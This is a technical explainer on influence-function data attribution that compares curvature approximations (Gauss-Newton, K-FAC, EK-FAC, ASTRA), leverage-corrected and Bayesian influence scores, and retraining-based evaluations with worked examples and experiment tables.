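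Including low-curvature directions makes the scores more accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, with λ set to 0.0001. They computed scores using only the directions with estimated eigenvalues above 0.1, then above 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001, and used the linear datamodelling score (LDS) to compare each set with retraining. Restricting the scores to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. The LDS also kept rising after the solver had converged in the high-curvature directions but was still making progress in the flatter ones. Heavy damping and early stopping both suppress the useful contribution of these flatter directions.

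### Block-diagonal matrices, K-FAC and EK-FAC

Structured approximations avoid iteration by replacing F with a matrix that can be inverted directly. The simplest keeps the curvature within each layer and sets the blocks between layers to zero, so each layer has its own, much smaller matrix to invert. The discarded blocks measure how similarly the weights of two layers change the outputs.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries of F, which link different layers, can distort influence scores. In the coin model with logit a × b, a and b act as two layers with one weight each. At p = 0.7 the full F is singular, but its pseudo-inverse gives the same scores as the one-parameter coin, such as −1 between a tail and a head. Without the off-diagonal entries, F is invertible, but that score becomes −2. All the scores double for any nonzero a and b, because the approximation calculates each layer's response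 to a deletion as if the other layer stayed fixed.

Published arguments for dropping the off-diagonal blocks cover simple cases. *Better Hessians Matter* reports that an analysis of networks with one hidden layer found that cross-entropy multiplies the off-diagonal terms by p(1 − p), which shrinks during training. But the same kind of factor also multiplies the diagonal blocks of G, so the off-diagonal blocks may not shrink relative to them. A more recent proof shows that their relative size does shrink as the number of classes grows, for linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation. In the trained digit classifiers of *Better Hessians Matter*, the share of G in the blocks between layers fell only slightly during training and rose strongly with depth.

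Even one layer's block can be too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) in 2015 to compress it. Let a be the layer's inputs on one example and δ the gradient with respect to its weighted sums, before the activation function. The gradient for the layer's weights is the outer product δaᵀ, so the exact block is the average of

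aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ,

where ⊗, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC averages the two parts separately and then combines them. This leaves two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, and the inverse of the Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of their inverses.

K-FAC averages inputs and gradients separately, so it loses any association between them. Suppose a logistic model has an input of 1 on half the examples and 3 on the other half. Its predictions are uncertain on the first half, with p(1 − p) = 0.25, and confident on the second, with p(1 − p) = 0.05. The weight's entry in F is ½(1 × 0.25 + 9 × 0.05) = 0.35. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 5, by the average p(1 − p), 0.15, and gets 0.75. Influence scores computed from that weight alone would be less than half their correct size.

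EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along that eigenvector, using labels drawn from the model. In the example, this restores 0.35. In a real layer, the eigenvectors may also be wrong, and EK-FAC cannot rotate them.

| Approximation | What it discards from the one above |
|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton, G (equal to F for softmax) | R, the part of H that comes from the curvature of the outputs |
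| Block-diagonal G | coupling between layers |
| EK-FAC | coupling between K-FAC's eigenvectors within a layer |
| K-FAC | the measured curvature along each eigenvector |

These savings make the method practical for large models. For ten layers of width 1,000, decomposing the full matrix would take about 10²¹ operations, compared with about 10¹⁰ for EK-FAC. EK-FAC's storage also grows in proportion to the number of weights instead of their square. K-FAC and EK-FAC both approximate F, which for the usual losses is the Gauss–Newton matrix, as the online explainer *Influence functions* correctly states. Making these approximations more accurate will therefore not recover R.

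### Large language models and ASTRA

In the 2023 work that appliedAI summarised, Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC suits this scale because the same decomposition can be reused for every query. Finding the most influential passages still requires a gradient for each candidate, which amounts to a backward pass over the whole training set. A keyword-based filter (TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rarer words) takes little compute and can narrow the candidates first.

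EK-FAC's main limitation is that extra computation does not make it more accurate. An iterative solver does improve with more steps, but slowly. Wang and colleagues combine them in ASTRA, which uses the EK-FAC matrix P to rescale each update:

x ← x − α(P + λ̃I)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − v].

If the solver starts from zero with α = 1 and λ̃ = λ, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. P changes how fast the solver converges but not the solution it converges to, because the bracketed term is still zero only at x = (G + λI)⁻¹v.

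Suppose a direction has eigenvalue 0.001 and EK-FAC estimates it as 0.002. Without damping, inverting the estimate gives a factor of 500 instead of the correct 1,000. Starting from 500 with α = 0.5, each ASTRA step cuts the error by a quarter, so 20 steps bring the factor to about 998. Ordinary steps with the same α would cut the error by only 0.05% each.

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC at equal damping, so damping does not account for the differences. They tested small networks on tabular and image data, the image-recognition network ResNet-9, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For each setting they used 100 test examples and 100 random halves of the training set, and they fine-tuned 1,000 GPT-2 models to measure the true effects in that setting. ASTRA had the higher LDS in almost every setting, often around 0.5, and usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

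The largest gain was on ResNet-9. Averaging the scores of several models trained from different random seeds gave an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC needs further independence assumptions for ResNet-9's convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. ASTRA was also easier to tune. Wang and colleagues searched for the best step size in four settings, and it was always 0.01 for ASTRA but ranged from 0.01 to 1 for the ordinary solver.

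These results are good evidence that solving the damped G system accurately improves influence scores. They include no comparison with H, so they don't show how much including R would help.

### Lev and Wilson's error bound

*The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* bounds the distance between the parameters after an influence step with F and those after leave-one-out retraining. The bound's proof has the flaw described earlier when the penalty has a kink, so take a model with no penalty. Leaving out numerical constants, which the proof does not track consistently, the distance is at most

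QK²g/(n²μ²) + Mg²/(n²μ³) + βeg/(nμ²).

Here g is the length of the deleted example's gradient, and μ is a positive lower bound on the curvature. Q bounds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, K bounds how fast the outputs change with the parameters, and M bounds how fast the Hessian changes. As in the bound of Kunstner and colleagues, β bounds the second derivatives of the outputs. Finally, e is the average size of a prediction error.

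| Term | Source of the error | Order in n | When it vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK²g/(n²μ²) | the curvature matrix still includes the deleted example | 1/n² | only in trivial cases, such as a zero gradient |
| Mg²/(n²μ³) | the Hessian changes as the parameters move | 1/n² | the loss is quadratic in the parameters |
| βeg/(nμ²) | F leaves out R | 1/n | every prediction error is zero, or the outputs are linear |

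An influence step with H has only the first two kinds of error. The last term comes from using F instead of H. Since H − F = R, the identity for the difference of two inverses gives F⁻¹ − H⁻¹ = F⁻¹RH⁻¹. Multiplying by the gradient and dividing by n gives a vector whose length is at most ‖R‖g/(nμ²), and ‖R‖ is at most βe.

The preprint defines its error quantity as a sum over all training examples, but this derivation shows that the proof leads to the bound only if that quantity is an average. With a sum, the last term would not shrink as n grows.

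With the average, the last term shrinks as 1/n, but the change that the influence step estimates is also at most of order g/(nμ). Dividing the term by this bound gives βe/μ, which does not depend on n. More data therefore reduces the absolute error but not necessarily the relative error. In the two-input model from earlier, for example, scores computed with F stay about 20% too small however many examples there are.

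The bound is also loose. In that model, βe/μ is about 2.1 if μ is the curvature at the fit, so the bound allows an error about twice the size of the actual change. A low training loss does not guarantee a small ratio, because μ tends to shrink along with e under cross-entropy without a penalty.

As stated, the assumptions exclude neural networks. Lev and Wilson assume that each example's loss is strongly convex, which rules out even logistic regression with two parameters, because the loss on a single example is flat in one direction. It is enough for the proof that the whole objective and its quadratic approximation are strongly convex, but this is seldom true for networks either. Lev and Wilson argue that similar conditions are likely to hold locally for networks, and they rely on experiments.

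### Lev and Wilson's experiments

In a cross-validation experiment, Lev and Wilson trained a two-layer network on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used a hidden layer 30,000 units wide and a tiny weight penalty, which they expected to make the Hessian badly conditioned. After each of the first ten epochs (passes over the training data), they estimated the test loss by using influence steps to remove 6,000 examples, about a fifth of the training set, and measuring the loss on those examples. They averaged five such estimates.

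The Fisher version followed the actual test loss and took 485 seconds, while the Hessian version took 967 seconds and gave invalid estimates of the loss. Reducing LiSSA's step size from 1/500 to 1/750 did not fix the estimates. Negative eigenvalues of H would explain the failure, since a smaller step does not make the iteration converge when they are present.

Their attribution test used ResNet-18, a larger image network pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it to distinguish planes from cars and computed scores for the 30 test images with the highest loss. The Fisher version took 638 seconds and the Hessian version took 1,501. Both versions found the same most influential training images, and their scores always differed by less than 20% of the largest score.

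The operation count implies a time saving of a quarter, but the measured savings were a half and 57%. Some of the difference presumably comes from how the software implements second derivatives.

The agreement between scores is only limited support for using F in place of H. A gap of almost 20% of the maximum could reverse the sign of most of the smaller scores. The test also involved no retraining, so it measured the agreement between F and H but not the accuracy of either. The conditions favoured F because ResNet-18 uses ReLU activations, which make R zero within each layer, and because a pretrained network should make few errors on planes and cars.

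Lev and Wilson also used influence scores to find and remove training examples that made a classifier or regression less fair, on Adult and two other datasets. Fisher and Hessian scores worked about equally well, after a manual search for solver settings that suited both. With other step sizes, the Hessian version failed to improve fairness or damaged the model's performance.

### What replacing H with G costs on small networks

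*Better Hessians Matter* removes the solver from the comparison by using networks small enough to work with the full matrices. The dataset has 1,797 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits, of which 1,617 are used for training. The networks use tanh activations, which are smooth and curved, so R is present within layers as well as between them. For each setting, Hong and his co-authors drew 100 random halves of the training set and retrained on each from 50 random seeds, about 5,000 runs in all.

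H generally gave the highest LDS, followed closely by G and then by block-diagonal G, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows how much of the total drop in LDS from H to K-FAC comes from each of the four steps, for a network with eight layers and 16 units per layer.

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H to G | 71.6% | 19.4% | 5.2% |
| G to block-diagonal G | 13.1% | 26.3% | 47.0% |
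| Block-diagonal G to EK-FAC | −2.3% (a gain) | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 17.6% | 24.0% | 39.2% |

Each column adds up to 100, so the figures are shares of a total, although the accompanying text calls the 71.6 a drop in percentage points. The total also differs between columns. The methods performed more alike after 1,000 epochs, so 47% of the loss there is not necessarily larger than 13% of the loss after 10 epochs.

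Dropping R was thus the most damaging step early in training and the least damaging at the end. This fits the measured size of R relative to H, which fell sharply during training and then levelled off. R's relative size grew with network depth, but the share of lost LDS due to dropping R did not grow steadily. After 100 epochs, that share was 11.7% with one layer, 39.7% with four and 19.4% with eight.

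The distance between two matrices poorly predicted how much the LDS fell when one replaced the other. Hong et al. multiplied training gradients by each approximate inverse and then by H, and measured how far the results were from the original gradients. The step from H to G caused only 3.5% of this total error after 10 epochs, but 71.6% of the drop in LDS. Evidently, a small error in a direction that affects many scores can lower the LDS more than large errors in other directions.

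At 1,000 epochs, the last three steps account for almost 95% of the loss. ASTRA is designed to undo these steps, since it starts from EK-FAC and converges to damped G. Solving for G more accurately is therefore likely to help more than restoring R when a network is trained to convergence, though the reverse may be true when training stops early.

### Reconciling the experiments

Both sets of results can be right because the papers invert H differently. *Better Hessians Matter* decomposes H exactly, so a moderately sized negative eigenvalue causes no numerical problems. Lev and Wilson use an iterative solver that diverges on such an eigenvalue. An accurate inverse of H can outperform an accurate inverse of F, even though a failed inverse of H does worse than both.

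Damping also hides the difference between the matrices. In the fairness experiments, LiSSA ran for 2,000 steps with a step size of 1/500 on Adult and 1/2,000 on the other two datasets. By Wang and colleagues' formula, stopping there adds damping of about 0.25 on Adult and 1 on the others. In the two-input model, where undamped Fisher scores are 20% smaller than Hessian scores, damping of 0.25 reduces the gap to 13% and damping of 1 reduces it to 7%. But damping of 1 also shrinks the Hessian scores to 28% of their correct size. The digit experiment used no damping, so it was more likely to detect the effect of R.

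Training stage explains only part of the contrast. ResNet-18 started from a pretrained network, which resembles the late-training case where R mattered little. The Adult cross-validation covered the first ten epochs, when prediction errors should be larger and one might expect H to do better. The solver is a more plausible explanation for the Adult result.

Neither study tests an accurately solved H on a large network. Such a test would need a solver that can handle negative eigenvalues, the same range of damping for both matrices, and retraining to check the scores. The digit networks have no attention or convolutional layers, and very wide networks may behave more like linear models, with a smaller R. Hong and his co-authors also used only one cut-off, 0.0001, which could affect H and G differently.

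### Losses that are not likelihoods

Training a diffusion model usually means minimising the squared error of its noise predictions. This loss, averaged over noise levels, is not the negative log-likelihood of the image, so the information equality does not connect the Hessian of the loss to the Fisher information of the model's distribution over images. That Fisher information would also be very hard to compute.

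The split H = G + R still holds, because it uses only the chain rule. For the loss ½‖prediction − noise‖², the Hessian with respect to the outputs is the identity matrix. So G is the average of JᵀJ over images, noise levels and noise draws, weighted across noise levels as in the training loss. G has no negative eigenvalues, and the same solvers and layer-by-layer approximations apply to it.

G also equals the Fisher of an auxiliary model in which the noise is normally distributed, with the network's prediction as its mean and a variance of 1. Drawing targets from this distribution gives an unbiased estimate of G. The auxiliary model serves only to compute G and need not describe how the noise was generated.

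As with any repeated input, only the average prediction error at each noisy image contributes to R. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from either of two training images, with noise of 1 in some pixel if it came from the first and −1 if it came from the second. A prediction of 0 is wrong by 1 in both cases, but the errors cancel and contribute nothing to R. A prediction of 0.3 leaves an average error of 0.3, which R multiplies by the second derivative of the output. R is therefore zero if the network predicts, for each noisy image, the average noise over the training images that could have produced it, even though the loss stays well above zero. A network that did this perfectly would tend to reproduce its training images, so one that generates new images must leave some average error, which makes G only an approximation to H.

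The same approach works for other losses that are convex in the outputs. For example, the smoothed hinge loss has a Gauss–Newton matrix even though an SVM gives no label probabilities. If the loss is not convex in the outputs, A can have negative eigenvalues, and G then loses the stability that makes it useful.

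## Comparing influence scores with retraining

An influence score is only a first-order estimate, even with the exact Hessian. The formula assumes that the fit keeps changing at its initial rate as the example's weight is reduced to zero. In linear regression, we can calculate the resulting error exactly. For other models, we have to retrain without the example and compare the actual change with the estimate.

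### Leverage

Take a linear regression with the loss ½(xᵀθ − y)², and let eᵢ be the prediction error on example i, so that gᵢ = eᵢxᵢ. At the fit all n gradients sum to zero, so the gradients of the other n − 1 examples sum to −gᵢ. Their Hessians sum to nH − xᵢxᵢᵀ. Because the loss is quadratic, a parameter change Δ turns the sum of their gradients into exactly −gᵢ + (nH − xᵢxᵢᵀ)Δ. Refitting makes this zero:

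(nH − xᵢxᵢᵀ)Δ = gᵢ.

Now try a multiple of the influence step, Δ = c(1/n)H⁻¹gᵢ. The left side becomes c(1 − hᵢ)gᵢ, where

hᵢ = (1/n)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

The equation holds if c = 1/(1 − hᵢ), so the exact change is

Δ = (1/n)H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

Statisticians call hᵢ the leverage of the example. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the features. In the earlier regression with 100 examples and one coefficient, an example with a feature of 2 has leverage 4/100 = 0.04. Dividing the influence step of −0.06 by 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 gives −0.0625, which matches the result of refitting.

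The leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 50 parameters and 100 examples they average 0.5, so a typical influence step is about half as long as the change from retraining. Unequal leverages can change the ranking of examples. An example with a predicted effect of 1.0 and leverage 0.1 has an actual effect of 1.1, while one with a predicted effect of 0.8 and leverage 0.5 has an actual effect of 1.6.

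### Newton steps and rescaled influence

The equation for Δ uses the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. In other models, solving the same equation gives one Newton step towards the new fit. The step is exact only if the loss is quadratic, because otherwise the curvature changes as the parameters move.

The Hessians of the ten coin flips sum to 2.1, or 1.89 without one tail. The Newton step for deleting a tail is therefore 0.7/1.89 = 0.370, compared with 0.333 for the influence step and 0.405 for the refit. The Newton step is still smaller than the refit because p(1 − p) shrinks as p rises. A second Newton step brings the total to 0.405.

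Computing Newton steps for many groups is difficult because each group needs its own inverse Hessian. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) instead computes a Newton step for each example alone and adds the steps up. In models such as logistic regression, each example's Newton step is its influence step divided by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ now includes the factor p(1 − p). This correction adds almost no computation.

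| Flips deleted | Influence step | Rescaled influence | Newton step | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | −0.143 | −0.159 | −0.159 | −0.154 |
| One tail | 0.333 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.405 |
| Two tails | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.833 | 1.099 |
| Three tails | 1.000 | 1.111 | 1.429 | no finite value |

The coin is a hard case for adding up single-example steps because every flip has the same input. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the gap between rescaled influence and the Newton step, which grows with the square of the group's size and with the overlap between the examples' curvatures. The curvatures of two examples with thousands of features usually overlap very little.

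A more accurate parameter change doesn't always give a more accurate change in test loss. When a tail is removed from the training data and the model is retrained, the loss on a new head falls by 0.105. The influence score predicts a fall of 0.100, and the Newton step multiplied by the test gradient predicts 0.111, which is no better. The influence step is too short, but a linear approximation of the test loss overstates the fall, which happens to offset that error.

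Rubinstein and Hopkins tested logistic regressions on precomputed features of photographs, emails and sound recordings. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, either at random or in clusters of similar examples, and refitted the models. On all five datasets, the rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes, while plain influence usually underestimated them. On 1,800 dog and fish photographs with 2,048 features each, plain influence became accurate only under strong regularisation.

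### Many parameters per example

In *Newfluence*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) derive the same correction from high-dimensional statistics. They study models whose output is linear in the parameters, with normally distributed features and a smooth, strongly convex penalty. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, plain influence equals (1 − hᵢ) times the true effect, plus a much smaller error.

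Their simulations used penalised logistic regression with twice as many parameters as examples. Under a weak penalty, the leverages averaged about 0.69, so plain influence was on average less than a third of the right size. It was much better at ranking the examples. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.88 for plain influence, meaning that 94% of pairs were in the right order, and about 1.00 for the corrected version. Under a penalty 1,000 times stronger, the leverages averaged about 0.05 and both rankings were perfect. The likelihood's part of H equals F in this model, so the error did not come from the choice between H and F.

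*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* shows how the errors grow when one removes k of n examples from a logistic regression with d normally distributed features. The results apply when k and d are both much smaller than √n. For a random group, the parameters typically move by about √(kd)/n. Dividing the paper's error bounds by this distance, and ignoring constants and logarithms, gives relative errors of about

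- (k + d)/n for the influence step
- √(kd)/n for the Newton step.

With a million examples, 100 features and one deletion, the relative error is about 1 in 10,000 for influence functions and 1 in 100,000 for the Newton step. The Newton step's advantage is smallest when the number of deleted examples, k, is about equal to the number of features, d. If the deleted group is the worst possible one instead of a random one, and k is larger than d, the bounds no longer distinguish the two methods.

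In classical theory, an example's influence depends only on that example and the population. When a model has as many parameters as training examples, it also depends on all the other training examples. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) derives the exact limiting distribution of the squared parameter change from deleting one example, for convex losses with a squared penalty and normally distributed inputs. For squared loss, this is a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, scaled in proportion to the model's mean squared test error. Half of all examples then have less than 0.46 times the average squared change, and one in twenty has more than 3.8 times the average, so a test that deletes a few random examples will mostly measure small effects. In simulated classification, examples near the decision boundary had the most influence on average.

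### What TRAK's approximations cost

TRAK, the attribution method that scores examples with projected gradients, approximates retraining in three steps. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse the error of each:

1. Replace the model's output with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters.
2. Project the gradients at random from d dimensions to k.
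3. Apply the leverage-corrected influence formula. (TRAK's designers dropped the correction in practice because it made little difference to their results.)

If a model's outputs are linear in its parameters, the residual term R is zero and the Hessian equals G. Tong and colleagues find that the error from this step is of the same order of magnitude as the influence itself, even though they assume a well-specified model. TRAK uses the log-odds of the actual label as its output. With three or more classes, these log-odds are nonlinear in the parameters even when the logits are linear, so this choice of output can create a residual term that a softmax model would not otherwise have. The leverage-corrected formula adds an error that is smaller by a factor of about √n.

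Projection shrinks an example's influence on itself to about k/d of its original size, but shrinks its influence on an unrelated test example only to about √(k/d). If k is too small, the two kinds of influence become hard to tell apart. The table shows this for a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. The last column is above 1 if even a weak influence of an example on itself exceeds a strong influence on an unrelated example.

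| Estimate | Self-effect, 5th percentile | Unrelated effect, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Straight-line outputs | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| With the leverage-corrected formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected to 100 dimensions | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 dimensions | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 dimensions | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

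Treating the model's outputs as linear made the estimated effects 60% to 80% too large here, but large effects could still be told from small ones. TRAK can therefore identify the most influential examples if k is large enough, even if it doesn't get their exact order or the exact size of their effects right. The main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

### The proximal Bregman response

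Retraining a neural network changes more than the contribution of the deleted example. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the difference between retraining and an influence estimate into five parts:

| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from a random start can end at a different minimum from retraining from the current weights |
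| Proximity gap | Damping acts as a penalty on leaving the current weights |
| Non-convergence gap | If training stopped early, further training also improves the fit to all the other data |
| Linearisation error | The fit does not change at a constant rate as the example loses weight |
| Solver error | The solver only approximates the inverse |

Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were larger than the linearisation and solver errors in every kind of network they tried, from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model. All five were small in logistic regression with a penalty. The researchers conclude that the scores for networks estimate what they call the proximal Bregman response, rather than the effect of retraining.

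Let θˢ be the trained weights, which need not be at a minimum. The response to deleting example i is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ) − (1/n)ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The middle term rewards a higher loss on the deleted example, and the last term keeps the weights close to θˢ. Dⱼ keeps the model's outputs on the training inputs close to what they were. It is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which a convex function rises above its tangent:

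Dⱼ(θ) = ℓⱼ(f) − ℓⱼ(fˢ) − ∇ℓⱼ(fˢ)ᵀ(f − fˢ),

where f and fˢ are the outputs on example j at θ and θˢ, and the gradients are with respect to the outputs. For cross-entropy, Dⱼ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new predicted probabilities from the old ones, and the label cancels out.

Differentiating Dⱼ with respect to θ gives Jⱼᵀ(∇ℓⱼ(f) − ∇ℓⱼ(fˢ)), which is zero at θˢ however early training stopped. Differentiating again gives JⱼᵀAⱼJⱼ plus the second derivatives of the outputs multiplied by the same difference of gradients. In the training Hessian, the prediction errors stand in the place of that difference and produce R. Here the difference is zero at θˢ, so R vanishes and the Hessian is exactly G + λI. The first-order response is

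(1/n)(G + λI)⁻¹gᵢ.

G is the right matrix for this question by construction, whether or not the model is well specified. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped Gauss–Newton score as exact. The score is exact for the rate of change at θˢ, but using it to estimate the effect of deleting a whole example still introduces linearisation error.

In the earlier two-input model, refitting changed the parameter by −0.00034, and the change predicted with G was −0.00027. With negligible damping, the predicted change is the proximal Bregman response. Refitting can move the model's outputs towards the actual labels at both inputs, while the proximal Bregman response keeps them close to their old values.

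Early stopping makes a larger difference. Suppose training on 1,000 flips, 700 of them heads, stops at p = 0.9. Training to convergence without one of the tails lowers the logit by 1.35, almost entirely because the further training brings p down to about 0.7. The proximal Bregman response with no damping and the influence formula with G both give an increase of 0.010.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with all three kinds of outcome for networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits. The table gives rank correlations for the change in test loss.

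| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The high correlations in the last column are convincing, but the near-zero correlations for retraining are less convincing because the experiments deleted only 20 randomly chosen examples. With so few examples, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction. Random examples also tend to have small effects, which training noise can hide.

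*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Roger Grosse and colleagues, applies the same interpretation to language models and uses G + λI.

### Why users still want retraining

Someone deciding whether to drop a data source, or how much to pay its owner, needs to compare a training run that includes the source with one that doesn't. The proximal Bregman response doesn't describe either run. Bae and colleagues argue that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need the exact effect of retraining. This is reasonable when a person will check the examples found. They also argue that retraining an unconverged model mostly measures the effect of training for longer. This applies when training continues from the trained weights, but not when comparing two full runs of equal length, with and without the example, because both include the same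 amount of training.

Which matrix does better also depends on the standard of comparison. If the standard is the proximal Bregman response, G is more accurate than H by definition, so only retraining can show whether leaving out R does any harm. In the digit experiments by Hong and his co-authors, H usually predicted retrained outputs slightly better than G.

### Language models trained without chosen data

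Retraining a language model once per example is out of the question. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues instead tested whether influence scores find training sentences that are already known to matter. For each of four grammatical patterns, they proceeded as follows:

1. Find the sentences in the corpus that contain the pattern.
2. Train one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences.
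3. Keep the test sentences that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
4. Score a sample of five million training sentences and count how many of the ten highest-scoring ones contain the pattern.

They ranked training sentences by the difference between two scores, one for a correct test sentence and one for a nearly identical incorrect sentence. They repeated the procedure for facts, such as which country a city is the capital of.

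| Property | Largest share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, web and public-domain corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation to F, did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which uses training-label gradients, did slightly better on facts. A plain gradient comparison with no curvature matrix was consistently the weakest. But BM25, the keyword-matching formula, found reflexives every time and matched the best influence method on question word order.

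The evidence is stronger for grammar than for facts. In the largest model, removing the sentences with negation-dependent words lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the sentences about a fact lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models evidently learned many facts from other text. A low share in the table is not always a mistake, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn reflexives. Sindlinger and colleagues cite concurrent work by Dai and colleagues, who tested such indirect evidence and found that removing the most influential sentences without the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number at random.

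The retraining in this study shows that a group of sentences matters, but not that a high-scoring sentence matters more than a low-scoring one in the same group. The scores use gradients scaled to length 1, so they don't predict the size of an effect. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained with only one random seed at each corpus size.

### Replacing the inverse with the identity

Without a curvature matrix, the score is gₜᵀgᵢ. Heavy damping gives approximately the same score, up to scale, because (H + λI)⁻¹ approaches I/λ as λ grows. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, argue that this score often works better than scores that use an approximate inverse. They fine-tuned an image network on five datasets with human labelling errors, removed the 5% of training examples with the most harmful scores, and retrained five times.

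| Scores used to remove 5% | Mean test accuracy over the five datasets |
|---|---|
| None (all data kept) | 80.90% |
| EK-FAC | 81.26% |
| LiSSA | 82.05% |
| Gradient product | 82.27% |
| Each example's gradient product with itself | 82.45% |
| Gradient product, averaged over five perturbed models | 82.93% |

The gradient product ran more than 100 times faster than EK-FAC and LiSSA. Its lead over LiSSA was only 0.22 percentage points, and LiSSA was ahead on two of the five datasets. The table doesn't include random removal.

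This experiment tests whether a score can find bad labels, which is easier than predicting a retraining effect. The product of an example's gradient with itself ignores the test data, yet it beat the ordinary gradient product. A large gradient is often enough to reveal a wrong label. Yang and colleagues claim only that the gradient product reliably indicates whether an example helps or harms, and they warn that it can fail if the model is undertrained. Its sign was wrong for many images in Koh and Liang's digit experiment. It also depends on the units of the parameters, so it cannot predict the size of a change.

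### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, presented at ICLR 2026, avoids inversion by sampling many nearby models. Let the parameters vary at random around the trained weights, with probability proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²).

The predicted effect of deleting example i on test example t is then the covariance of their two losses over these random parameters. If the losses are nearly linear over the range that the parameters cover, this covariance is close to

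(1/n) gₜᵀ(H + (γ/n)I)⁻¹gᵢ,

the damped influence estimate. When the losses curve, the covariance also reflects the curvature that the influence formula leaves out.

The coin example can be calculated exactly. With γ = 0, the covariance between the loss on a tail and the loss on a head is −0.105, the same as the change after refitting. The match is partly luck, because the covariance is a first-order estimate of the change in the average loss over the random parameters, which actually falls by 0.111.

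For a network, the method takes small gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards the trained weights. At each sampled set of weights, it records the loss on every training and test example of interest. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares the results with retraining on random subsets of CIFAR-10, repeating the whole experiment five times. The method's LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's, slightly higher with small datasets and slightly lower with large ones. Both methods beat TRAK and the plain gradient comparison. In a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of sampling.

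EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method in the image experiments. For the largest language models tested, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster, because EK-FAC has to build its matrices before scoring anything. That comparison used only 400 training passages and 18 queries, and it did not include retraining, so it did not measure accuracy at that size.

### A retraining test

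A test of a curvature matrix should keep the gradients, the solver and the retraining runs the same and change only the matrix. The following steps make such a comparison informative:

1. **Retrain with several seeds.** Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2026), in *F-INE*, warn that an example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Suppose that changing the seed moves a test loss by 0.01 (one standard deviation) and deleting an example moves it by 0.001. Getting the standard error down to half the effect takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without.

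2. **Remove subsets as well as single examples.** If a group has a combined effect of 0.02, two runs with it and two without achieve the same relative precision. Single deletions should include examples with high predicted effects, since random ones mostly do little. Groups also reveal interactions that adding up scores will miss. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, for instance, the simpler influence scores filled small selections of clothing images with only a few classes, while a score that included interactions kept the classes as varied as random selection did.

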